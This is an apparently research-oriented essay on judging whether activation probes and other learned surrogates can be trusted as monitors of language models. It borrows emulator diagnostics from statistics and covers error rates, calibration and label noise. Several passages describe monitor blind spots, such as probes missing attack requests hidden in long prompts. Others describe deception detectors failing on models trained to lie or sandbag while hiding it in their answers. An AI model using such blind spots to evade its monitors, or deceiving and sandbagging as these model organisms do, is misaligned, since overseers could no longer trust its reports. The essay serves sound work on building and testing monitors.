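# How far to trust learned surrogates that predict model behaviour from internal signals

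## What emulators and probes are, and how far they are alike

A learned surrogate for a language model is a second, usually far smaller model that uses the language model's internal activations to predict what it is doing or is about to do. The simplest surrogates are probes, which are often just a weighted sum of those activations. AI developers already use probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the research behind the probes Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below a reviewing model, an investigating agent and, eventually, human staff.

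When a team builds a probe that scores well on a test set, someone must decide whether to approve it for monitoring a model in use, where a missed case can do harm and a false alarm can block a legitimate user. There is little settled practice for this decision. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood. However, statisticians have faced a similar decision since the 1980s in a field called computer experiments, where a fast statistical model stands in for a program that is too slow to run often. Their methods are the obvious ones to borrow if the two cases are similar enough.

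### Simulators and emulators

A simulator is a computer program that represents a system mathematically and takes a lot of computation to run. An engineer choosing the shape of a wing, for example, might use one to compute the airflow around each candidate shape, and a single run can take hours or days. A proper search would need thousands of runs, so the engineer runs the simulator on a modest number of shapes and fits an emulator to the results. The emulator is a statistical model that predicts the results for shapes not yet run and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) points out that almost any machine learning model can in principle serve as an emulator. But only some kinds produce their own uncertainty estimates, including the Gaussian process, which is the principal tool of the field.

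Bastos and O’Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, set out the construction. The simulator's output at an input x is fixed, but nobody knows it until the program has run. The emulator expresses this ignorance as a probability distribution. Before any runs, every input has an expected output m(x) and the same variance σ². Outputs at neighbouring inputs are correlated, and the correlation falls as the distance d between them grows; with a single input variable it is exp(−(d/ψ)²), where the "correlation length" ψ governs how fast it falls. Once the simulator has produced outputs y at a set of training inputs, the rules of conditional probability give a new mean and variance at every x:

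mean(x) = m(x) + t(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ (y − m)

variance(x) = σ² [1 − t(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ t(x)]

Here t(x) is the vector of correlations between x and each training input, A is the matrix of correlations among the training inputs, and m in the first line is the vector of expected outputs at those inputs.

With a single training run, the emulator's mean at the training input equals the observed output and its variance is zero. Half a correlation length away, the prediction retains 78% of the difference between the observed output and the prior expectation, and the variance has risen to 39% of σ². At a full correlation length, these figures are 37% and 86%. Further out, the run has practically no influence, and the emulator returns to its prior mean and variance. Its uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the training data, which is what one would want from a monitor. But this behaviour depends on the emulator's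 assumptions. If the simulator's output changes much faster in one region than elsewhere, a single correlation length will not fit both, and the stated intervals in the fast region will be too narrow. Bastos and O'Hagan therefore insist on testing an emulator's uncertainty as well as its predictions.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer computes an activation, a vector of typically several thousand numbers. A prompt of n tokens therefore produces n activations at every layer, and a probe usually uses those from a single layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, their target model (the model whose behaviour the surrogate predicts). Since the target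 model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it uses about a million times less than a separate language model reading the same conversations.

The linear probe has one learned weight for each number in the activation. It takes the weighted sum w·x at each token, averages over the tokens, adds a constant b, and passes the result through the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

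score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + the average of w·x over all tokens

Training adjusts w and b until texts with a positive label score high and the rest score low. The developer then picks a threshold and acts on every text that scores above it.

The way a probe averages over tokens can greatly affect its result. A harmful request of 100 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of program code contributes about one part in nine thousand to a plain average. An attention probe instead learns a second weight vector q and weights each token by exp(q·x) divided by the sum of exp(q·x) over all tokens, so a few important tokens can dominate. Other probes use the highest-scoring token, the last token, or the highest average over any short window. In a comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, the attention probe did best overall, but only slightly better than the plain average, and the last-token probe did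 poorly throughout. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation.

Larger surrogate networks can predict a model's activations as well as yes-or-no outcomes. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained networks on a target model's activations as it reads a prompt to forecast the average activation over an answer it has not yet begun. Some of these networks give a single best guess, while others, including one with about 350 million parameters, give a distribution over the answers that random sampling might produce. Researchers can then apply an ordinary probe to the forecast as if it came from a real answer. On a test set of odd model behaviours, forecasts from one of the best-guess networks outperformed a probe on the prompt alone in all four groups of behaviour, though only narrowly in some.

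The surrogate in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) starts as a copy of the target model and learns to predict, from one finished piece of reasoning, how often the target would reach the same answer again. It works from the tokens of that reasoning and computes its own activations rather than reading the target's, so it is a borderline case under the definition. Surrogate networks that describe activations in words need different tests.

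### The basic error measures

The most important error measures for a probe are its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Changing the threshold to lower one rate generally raises the other. Both rates also depend on the inputs, as two of the Gemini probes show. Kramár and colleagues trained these probes on short prompts and conversations, and set each threshold on validation data with a heavy penalty for flagging ordinary traffic.

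| Test inputs | Measure | Linear probe, plain average | Attention probe, best short window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests | False positive rate | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | False positive rate | 11.41% | 6.71% |
| Short attack requests | Miss rate | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Miss rate | 99.13% | 3.03% |

The linear probe looks only somewhat weaker than its rival on short prompts, but it is useless on long ones. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a surrogate was trained on and those it later receives. Long prompts are out of distribution for both probes, but only the rival still works on them. The short window made the difference, not attention alone, since a standard attention probe with the same kind of training missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

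Research papers often report a single figure instead, the AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but it can be badly misleading when deciding whether to approve one. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would tolerate, whereas a monitor works at one threshold, usually a strict one. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested probes for deceptive reports by AI agents, replaying transcripts from Gemini through a smaller open model to obtain activations. Their probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless turns, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs, or 7 out of 37. At 2%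 it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. These false alarms are counted per turn but the detections are counted per run. With about 16 turns to a run, the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm may well be higher than 1% even at the strictest of these settings.

Scores are calibrated when the probabilities they state match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of cases scoring 0.8 turn out positive. Good ranking does not guarantee calibration, since squaring calibrated scores would not change the AUROC but would make the probabilities wrong. McKenzie and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed a system that passes uncertain cases to a larger model. A score of 0.5 should mark the uncertain cases, but their probes were too poorly calibrated, so they used the median score instead.

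### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Emulators and probes are alike mostly in why people build them. Someone needs a quantity that takes a lot of computation to obtain, so they compute it for a limited number of cases and fit a faster predictor to those. The parallel is close for forecasts of behaviour. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how likely a model is to behave in a given way after each sentence of its reasoning. They sampled ten responses per prompt, cut each one off after every sentence, and let the model finish each fragment ten times. If the responses run to 50 sentences, that makes 5,000 completions for a single prompt. A probe that gives a usable estimate from one activation is worth having, and whoever relies on it needs to know its error for the same reason as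 an engineer who relies on an emulator to design a wing.

The parallel is looser for detection, where the behaviour is already in the text. The step that takes the most effort there is having a careful reader, human or machine, judge what the text contains, so the probe in effect emulates that reader rather than the language model.

The most serious difference is in the inputs. The engineer describes a wing by a few numbers, each with a lower and an upper limit, so the possible inputs form a box. Bastos and O’Hagan can therefore ask that the validation runs cover all of the input space where the emulator will be used, and warn that otherwise an emulator may pass its tests and still be wrong in some untested corner. Nobody can set such limits for next month's prompts, and users who want to evade a monitor will look for prompts unlike any in the test set. Working with activations doesn't solve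 this, because one can draw a box around the activations in the training data but can't predict which future prompts will land outside it. The 99.13% in the table is an example of what can happen with untested inputs.

Simulators and language models also differ in their randomness. *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (2026) states that most simulators in practical use are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Language models normally choose each token at random from a computed distribution. In the experiments of Kortukov and colleagues, between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour, led to both outcomes within ten samples. In one example, the model complied with a request 70% of the time if its reasoning opened with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time if it opened with "Alright, so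 I need to". The surrogate should therefore predict a probability, and the label is only an estimate of that probability. With ten samples and a true probability of 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14. The probes in that study were off by 0.1 to 0.2 on average for behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy, so some of their apparent error probably comes from noise in the labels.

This difference is one of degree, because some simulators are random too, such as models of earthquake ground motion, and statisticians have methods for them. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) describes the central design problem as a trade-off between repeating runs at the same input and exploring new inputs. He and Jiralerspong met the same trade-off with language models. They found that adding prompts helped more than adding answers per prompt, and that eight answers gave most of the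 benefit of sixteen. The distribution they forecast holds for one sampling rule, one chat template and one length limit, and a statistician would treat a model with any of these changed as a different simulator.

An emulator replaces the run, while a probe needs the run to be under way. This gives the probe an advantage over the wing emulator, which has only the inputs, because the probe can use intermediate results of the computation whose outcome it predicts. But it also means that timing matters. Kortukov and colleagues found that a probe trained only on final answers, which in effect detects behaviour already present, was significantly worse at predicting later behaviour than one trained on the whole response. Good detection is therefore not evidence that a probe can forecast. The metamodels of He and Jiralerspong come nearest to replacing the run. Using activations from an older model,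 Qwen2.5, they forecast the behaviour of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 only slightly less accurately than when they used those models' own activations.

Finally, most probes do not estimate the uncertainty in their scores. A score of 0.5 can mean either that the case is borderline or that it is unlike anything in the training data. Far from that data, a linear probe's scores also tend to become misleadingly confident, whereas a Gaussian process emulator would return to its prior. The further an activation lies along the direction of the probe's weights, the larger the weighted sum and the closer the score is to 0 or 1.

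*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) introduces a probe that measures its own uncertainty by placing a Gaussian process over possible classifiers of the activations. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier probing method that measured uncertainty. The probe reports separately how ambiguous the label is and how much evidence it has for its prediction. It gives a 57% probability that an olive is a fruit, with high confidence, which is close to the share of people who agree. For an invented word with hardly any examples, it gives 91% with low confidence, so an operator would be wise to disregard that figure. Wang and colleagues validated the method on images, and its value for monitoring language models remains to be shown. The distributions that He and Jiralerspong forecast describe how much the target model's answers vary, and overstate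 that variance by a factor of 1.3 to 2, but they do not measure how well the training data cover a given prompt.

### Three gaps between a test score and the truth

Bastos and O'Hagan distinguish comparing an emulator with its simulator from comparing the simulator with the physical world. An emulator can match its simulator perfectly and still be wrong about the physical world if the simulator is wrong. The same distinction is useful for surrogates of language models, with one addition.

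The gap from surrogate to label is how much the surrogate's output disagrees with the labels on held-out test data. Error rates, AUROC and calibration measure only this gap.

The gap from label to behaviour is the difference between what the labels record and what the operator cares about. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a language model compares an agent's report with the log of what the agent did, and labels the report deceptive if it materially misleads the user. The definition explicitly excludes the agent's intent. That definition is sensible, but an operator worried about deliberate deceit would be approving a detector for something else, and improving the probe would not change that.

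Probes perform differently in deployment than on test data because live traffic differs from any test set. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations from their test data and made half of the rest high-stakes, which is reasonable for comparing methods but unlike any real traffic. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. The paper advises anyone deploying such a probe to recalibrate it and measure its false positive rate on their own data.

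## Define the behaviour to be predicted and get trustworthy labels

Labels start to differ from the behaviour they are meant to record when a team decides what to predict and how to label examples, before anyone trains a surrogate. These mistakes are hard to find later because every later test uses the same labels as its standard.

### Write down what, when and over which inputs

The claim "this probe predicts refusal" is too vague to test. Whoever approves the probe needs to know what counts as a refusal, where in the text the probe makes its prediction, and which inputs the reported error was measured on.

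Levy and colleagues offer a definition general enough for most forecasts. A target model M takes a prompt P and produces some reasoning and an answer A. The forecaster sees this one run and must predict a statistic b(M, P, A), which describes the answers M would give to a stated set of related prompts, without running M on any of them. If the only related prompt is P itself, the statistic can be the probability that another run ends in A. If the related prompts are copies of P with one passage deleted, it can be how far each deletion lowers the probability of A. Many probes instead predict a property of the current run, such as whether its answer is correct, and success at that does not show that a probe can predict M's answers in new runs.

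The best design depends on which behaviour is being predicted. When Levy and colleagues appended a second copy of the prompt to the run, the rank correlation between forecasts and labels rose from 0.58 to 0.72 for deletions but fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.55, for repeated answers.

The labelling rules also determine which inputs a result covers. Levy and colleagues ran the target ten times on each prompt and assigned a label only if at least five runs produced an answer they could extract. For the deletion task, they kept only prompts where the answer appeared in at least 70% of the original runs, because otherwise ordinary randomness could look like an effect of the deletion. The rule is sensible, but it means the reported accuracy excludes prompts on which the model's answers vary too much to meet that threshold. An operator will encounter those prompts in use, as well as runs that never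 reach an answer.

A one-word name for a behaviour can leave out much of its definition. Kortukov and colleagues, whose forecasting probes are the main example below, studied six behaviours and labelled each response 1 or 0 by the following rules.

| Behaviour | A response counts as 1 if | What the name can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward, wealth seeking, survival instinct | it picks the answer letter that the dataset marks as showing the trait | Picking an option in a two-choice question is not the same as acting on it |
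| Refusal | a judge model finds that it gives substantial help with a harmful request | The label marks compliance, so a high score means that the model will probably not refuse |
| Prompt injection | it contains a short text tied to an instruction planted in the input | An injected instruction that leaves no such text behind goes uncounted |
| Sycophancy | it clears a forum user whom most readers blamed | A model that honestly disagrees with the readers counts as sycophantic |

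An engineer who set up an alarm using only the "refusal" probe's name would get it backwards. The direction of the sycophancy label is also unclear. The stated rule assigns a 1 to responses containing "NTA", the forum's abbreviation for a verdict in the user's favour, but a worked example in the paper's appendix assigns a 1 to a response with the opposite verdict. The example is probably a mistake, but anyone who reuses the data should check what 0 and 1 mean.

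Surrogates that forecast activations need a longer definition of the behaviour. He and Jiralerspong's forecasts also hold only for the layer they took activations from and for how they averaged them over the answer. A team that changed either would need new labels.

### Separate detection from forecasting

Detectors check for a behaviour in text already produced, while forecasters estimate how likely it is in text still to come. Both can use the same kind of probe on the same layer, and they differ almost entirely in their labels.

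Kortukov and colleagues compared them on four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each sentence of a response, they sampled new completions from that point and used the share that showed the behaviour as the label. They also recorded the activation at the end of the sentence, from what they call a middle layer, although in the smallest model it was layer 25 of 32. They trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation on 100 prompts per behaviour and tested it on 100 others.

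The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the forecast and the label, was between 0.2 and 0.3 for the three multiple-choice behaviours and mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 for the other three. Binarised accuracy is the share of forecasts that fall on the same side of 0.5 as the label. It ranged from 64% to 91% over the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, and exceeded 70% in 20 of them.

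An accuracy of 91% is less impressive than it sounds because, for some of these behaviours, one outcome is much more common than the other. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of its responses, so always predicting "no" would be right about 92% of the time. Mean absolute error is better evidence. By that measure, the probes beat a constant forecast of the dataset's average in every combination, so the activations contain information about the outcome.

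These figures also pool every sentence of a response, including the final answer, where the behaviour may already be in the text. A probe can score well on those sentences by detecting the behaviour rather than predicting it. Its error is probably larger than the pooled figure early in the reasoning, when there is still time to intervene. An approver should therefore ask for the error at the point where the surrogate will be used.

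Kortukov and colleagues' results support this. They compared their probe with a detector trained in the usual way, only on final answers, and scored both separately on the early, middle and late parts of the reasoning and on the final answer. The detector's forecasts were much worse early on, but the gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning, and the two probes performed about equally on the final answer. A team that tested them only on final answers would have seen little difference and might have picked the wrong one for early warning. The forecasts from Kortukov and colleagues' probe were good enough that they could steer responses by using them to choose among candidate sentences as the model wrote.

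### Allow for noise in the labels

With ten completions, the label for a forecast can only be a multiple of 0.1. The number of completions that show the behaviour follows a binomial distribution, so if the true probability is 0.5, the label is off by 0.12 on average. A perfect forecaster, which gives 0.5 every time, would therefore have a measured mean absolute error of 0.12 on such cases. This error falls to 0.07 at a true probability of 0.9, and to zero at 0 or 1.

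Noise in the labels may account for part of the reported probe errors of 0.1 to 0.3, but the averages alone don't show how much. If the outcome is close to 50/50 after most sentences in a dataset, an error of 0.15 may be nearly as low as a probe can score against these labels. If the model almost always does the same thing, nearly all of the 0.15 is the probe's own error. The number of completions per label also matters. The paper's main text gives ten for all four models, but its appendix gives 30 for the DeepSeek model, which would cut the average label error from 0.12 to 0.07 when the true probability is 0.5. A low error would then be easier to achieve for the DeepSeek probes than for the others.

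Squared errors make it possible to take the noise out. If the completions are independent and the probe has not trained on them, then on average

measured squared error = squared error of the forecast + p(1 − p)/n

where p is the true probability and n is the number of completions. Since p is unknown, the tester can estimate the last term from each label y as y(1 − y)/(n − 1). Suppose that a probe has a measured mean squared error of 0.04, a typical miss of 0.20, on cases where p is near 0.5. With ten completions the noise term is 0.025, which leaves 0.015 for the probe and a typical miss of about 0.12. It would be worth reporting this corrected figure next to the raw one, since it takes no further runs of the model.

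Noise also affects binarised accuracy. If the true probability is 0.6, ten completions give a label of 0.5 or lower 37% of the time, and a correct forecast is then marked wrong. At 0.7 this happens 15% of the time, and at 0.9 almost never. Even a perfect surrogate would therefore normally score well below 100% on a model that is often undecided.

Halving the noise in a label takes four times as many completions, for example 40 instead of ten. Extra completions are most useful in the test set, because noise in test labels adds directly to the reported error, while noise in training labels partly averages out over many examples. He and Jiralerspong followed this approach, comparing different numbers of sampled answers per training prompt but scoring every variant against sixteen answers per test prompt.

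### Check that the labels measure the behaviour

Sampling more completions doesn't help if the labelling rule picks out the wrong behaviour. Deception is the hardest behaviour to label, because the label depends on what the model believes and perhaps on what it is trying to achieve. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

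Labelling is difficult partly because a trained reflex can look like a plan. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, which it could do without intending to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. That could be deliberate concealment or just a habit of wording, and labelling it "deceptive" would assume the former. Telling the two apart takes experiments, such as changing what the model believes about its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

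Using prompts to elicit dishonesty can produce wrong labels. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions in a fiction. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. A probe trained on either kind of example might detect fiction or a change of context instead of dishonesty, and still score well on a test set built the same way.

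A common workaround is to ignore intent and label lies, defined as false statements that the speaker believes to be false. This label still requires evidence of belief. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the British AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked for such evidence in seven existing families of open-weight model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. They found little sign that most of these models believe the opposite of what they say. Some developers had checked only that their models behaved as intended. The developers of one family, which was trained to underperform on tests, wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging."

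Asking a model whether it has a behaviour is not a reliable way to label that behaviour. Many of these organisms are built on Llama-3.3-70B, which sometimes confesses to things it was never trained to do. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 40 questions about each of four hidden traits, and 17.5% to 20% of its answers were false confessions. The rate was at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. A dataset that used Llama's confessions as labels would therefore contain many errors.

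Labelling lies is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues point out. To show that a model is lying, the experimenter must establish what it really believes, and any method for doing that is itself a kind of lie detector. The test set can then contain only lies that some method can already uncover, and those may be easier to detect than the rest.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 new model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, covering seven hidden behaviours. One organism believes that the user is a woman, another fabricates academic citations, and a third gets maths questions wrong if they are in English. Each discusses its hidden behaviour openly in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but denies it in the answer. They discarded every run in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

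They then tested some of the beliefs on tasks outside the training data. For example, they asked the models to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery, where the verb ending depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. On such tasks, the gender organisms acted on their belief 60% of the time in the older Qwen model and 78% in the newer one. An organism from earlier work that was meant to treat its user as female had assumed a male user 23% of the time. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. They did not test the other four behaviours this way, so the evidence of belief is weaker for those.

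For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also assembled about 5,000 examples from models that a prompt had told to be honest or to lie. They used only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They ran four detectors on both kinds of data:

- The Apollo probe is a linear probe trained on contrasting honest and dishonest prompts, and it averages its score over the answer.
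- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and uses the activation at the yes-or-no reply.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 further yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities the model gives to each reply, without looking at activations.
- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model that looks for lies in the reasoning and the answer.

The study's main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives medians for the first three detectors.

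| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across 31 open models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. A team that tested only on prompted lies could have concluded that detection was getting easier. It is unknown whether the trend extends to trained lies.

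Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions they had used to create the gender organisms, without training it, and the results help explain the drop. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already at chance, so they fail on this style of lying whether or not it comes from training. The Did-You-Lie probe still reached 0.85, so training probably caused its drop on the trained versions.

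Part of the Apollo probe's failure lies in its threshold. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it ranks a lie above an honest answer about three-quarters of the time, yet at the chosen threshold it does hardly better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses would exceed it. They also re-ran an earlier published test of this probe and found that the test's code had set the threshold using scores for single tokens, although the probe was meant to judge whole responses. When the threshold was set using scores for whole responses, the share of deceptive responses caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. The definition of the prediction should therefore specify the unit each score applies to, such as a token or a whole response.

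The chain-of-thought judge performed best, at 0.82 on the organisms, but the comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues kept only runs whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge read that same reasoning. They also did not tell the models to hide anything from the judge. On prompted lies by Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, the judge scored only 0.53. The 0.82 therefore applies to lies that a model reasons about openly, and an operator can't assume that all lies are like this.

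Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tools in an audit. An operator can often avoid the question of belief by approving a probe for a narrower purpose, such as catching reports that contradict the log of an agent's actions.

### Test whether the result depends on the labelling method

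Sometimes a clearly defined behaviour can be measured in several ways. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The paper is mainly about distribution shift, but one experiment changed only the training label. One label was AlignScore, a small model's rating of how well an answer agrees with a reference answer. The other was a score between 0 and 1 from GPT-5 as a judge.

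The probes were evaluated by discarding the least trustworthy answers first and measuring how much the average quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 matches the best possible order of discarding, 0 is no better than random, and negative scores are worse than random. For short answers, the choice of training label made little difference when AlignScore was also used for grading, with scores of 0.69 for one label and 0.66 for the other. For longer answers to medical questions from the PubMedQA dataset, the choice of label determined how well the probes did. The third measure in the table, ROUGE-L, is based on word overlap with the reference answer.

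| Training label, long answers | Graded by AlignScore | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Language-model judge | −0.08 | −0.35 | 0.69 |

These results come from the same kind of data the probes were trained on, where probes normally do best. The probe trained on the judge's scores is either the best in the table or worse than random, depending on which label it is graded against. The two labels evidently differ on which long answers are good.

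The style of the answers may explain some of this. Stacey and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes answered the medical questions with a bare yes or no, which got low AlignScores. A judge might well accept a bare answer if it is right. A probe trained on AlignScore could score better by detecting whether the answer comes with an explanation, although Stacey and colleagues found that telling the two styles apart was not enough for good performance.

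It remains unclear which label is closer to the truth. One author compared 50 pairs of answers by hand in each of three datasets, none of which was PubMedQA. On news summaries, the only long texts in the three datasets, agreement with the human choices was 0.52 for the judge and 0.32 for AlignScore, where 1 is full agreement. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence in favour of the judge.

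The experiment used one dataset of long answers and one target model, so the size of the effect may not be typical, but the check is easy to repeat. Before training, a team can have people rate a sample of the outputs it cares about, then choose the label that best matches their ratings. After training, it can also score the probe against a second label. If the two scores differ as much as those in the table, the probe is not ready for approval, regardless of which score is higher.

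He and Jiralerspong acknowledge a related weakness in their own study. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, labels the odd behaviours they forecast, and they have not extensively validated its labels against human judgement. Their comparison between surrogates can tolerate some random labelling errors because these affect all the candidates, but an error rate for deployment would need better-validated labels.

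### Look for mislabelled cases in the test set

Even a well-chosen rule produces some wrong labels, and a few of them can badly distort the measurement of a low false positive rate. Suppose 1% of the "harmless" cases in a test set are actually harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 cases labelled harmless, 1,000 are harmful, and the probe flags 900 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 99,000. The tester counts 999 false positives and reports a rate of about 1%, ten times the true figure.

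In general, if e is the share of wrong labels among the "harmless" cases, f the true false positive rate and d the share of harmful cases that the probe catches, then

measured false positive rate = (1 − e)f + e·d

With e at 1% and d at 90%, the measured false positive rate cannot fall below 0.9%, even if the probe has no actual false positives. A team with a limit of 0.5% would reject the probe, or raise its threshold until it missed enough real attacks to pass. If two probes had the same actual false positive rate, the one that caught more attacks would look worse. Gemini's best probe had a measured rate of 0.7% on harmless coding requests, which is low enough for labelling errors to matter.

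*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports such labels in a check of eight randomly chosen false positives. One "benign" record was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, so the detector had correctly flagged a mislabelled record. Another was a request for sexually explicit fiction, which the labels did not cover. The paper notes that eight cases are too few to estimate a rate.

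In other cases the label is correct but measures something other than the intended behaviour. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examines language models that judge whether answers stick to their sources. The experimenters planted a false claim and labelled each answer by whether it repeated that claim, but the judges could flag any error. Human reviewers found no genuine false alarms among 25 apparent false positives. In 22 of them the judge had found a different, real error, two were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. With so small a sample, the true share of genuine false alarms could still be as high as about 12%.

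Wrong labels can be far more common than 1%. Cooney and colleagues examined a lie-detection dataset that labels an answer a lie if the model gets the question right under several harmless wordings but wrong under a wording that suggests harm. These labels depend on the answer key, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that the key is wrong or ambiguous for about a third of the underlying questions. A model used to check the labels disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" ones. The checking model also makes mistakes, and they are unsure how much the label errors affect published results. But if every label it disagreed with were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77 on this dataset.

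The first remedy is to have people review every test case labelled "harmless" that the probe flags. This is usually practical because there are few such cases (999 out of 100,000 in the worked example). They should also review a random sample of the cases the probe does not flag. If the same judge model labelled both the training and the test data, any kind of harmful request it overlooks is labelled "harmless" in both. The probe learns not to flag these requests, and the test counts each one as correct. Reviewing only the flagged cases would miss these errors.

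When there are too many cases for people to label, a small trusted sample can correct an estimate from a large one. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes tests of whether a model's failure rate exceeds a limit. The tests use a small random sample with both trusted labels and a judge's labels, and a larger sample with only the judge's labels. Suppose the judge marks 4% of responses as unsafe, and on the trusted sample it catches 80% of the unsafe responses and wrongly marks 2% of the safe ones. The basic correction then gives a true rate of (4 − 2)/(80 − 2), or about 2.6%.

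The small sample makes the corrected rate imprecise. If the 2% comes from ten mistakes on 500 safe responses, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8% to 3.2%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. A few thousand more trusted labels would narrow that range, but labelling another million responses with the same judge would hardly change it.

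## Check the predictions and their stated uncertainty on held-out data

Once a team trusts its labels, it can compare them with the surrogate's predictions on held-out cases. For an emulator, this means checking how large the errors are and whether their size is consistent with the emulator's stated uncertainty. An emulator with large errors can still be useful if its intervals are wide enough, but intervals that are too narrow can badly mislead an engineer even when the emulator is more accurate. Bastos and O'Hagan's diagnostics mainly test the uncertainty, and most have a counterpart for probes.

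### The diagnostics for emulators

An emulator of a deterministic simulator reproduces its training outputs exactly, so the tester has to run the simulator at new inputs, which should cover the whole region where the engineer will use the emulator. *Discussion*, a page in the documentation of the mogp-emulator software package, recommends placing some of these inputs close to training inputs and others far away. The close ones are a good test of the correlation length, because the emulator's stated uncertainty is smallest there. The page tentatively suggests at least three validation runs per input variable, compared with about ten for training.

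At each new input, the tester computes a standardised error:

standardised error = (observed − predicted) / predicted standard deviation

If the emulator is valid, about 95% of these errors fall between −2 and 2. With many validation runs, a few will probably fall outside this range, so the pattern of errors is usually more informative than any single value.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One very large error on its own | The simulator behaves irregularly near that input |
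| Large errors of the same sign in one region | The assumed trend m(x) is wrong there |
| Large errors close to training inputs | The correlation length is too long |
| Large errors with no pattern | The variance σ² is too small |
| Unusually small errors throughout | The variance σ² is too large |

Standardised errors at neighbouring inputs are correlated, so they can't be judged as if each were a separate test. The Mahalanobis distance summarises them in a way that allows for this. If r is the vector of raw errors and V is the matrix of variances and covariances that the emulator predicts for them, then

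M = rᵀ V⁻¹ r

If the errors were uncorrelated, M would be the sum of the squared standardised errors. For a valid emulator, the expected value of M is the number of validation runs. A much larger value means that the emulator understates its uncertainty, and a much smaller one means that it overstates it. Many textbooks use the square root of M instead.

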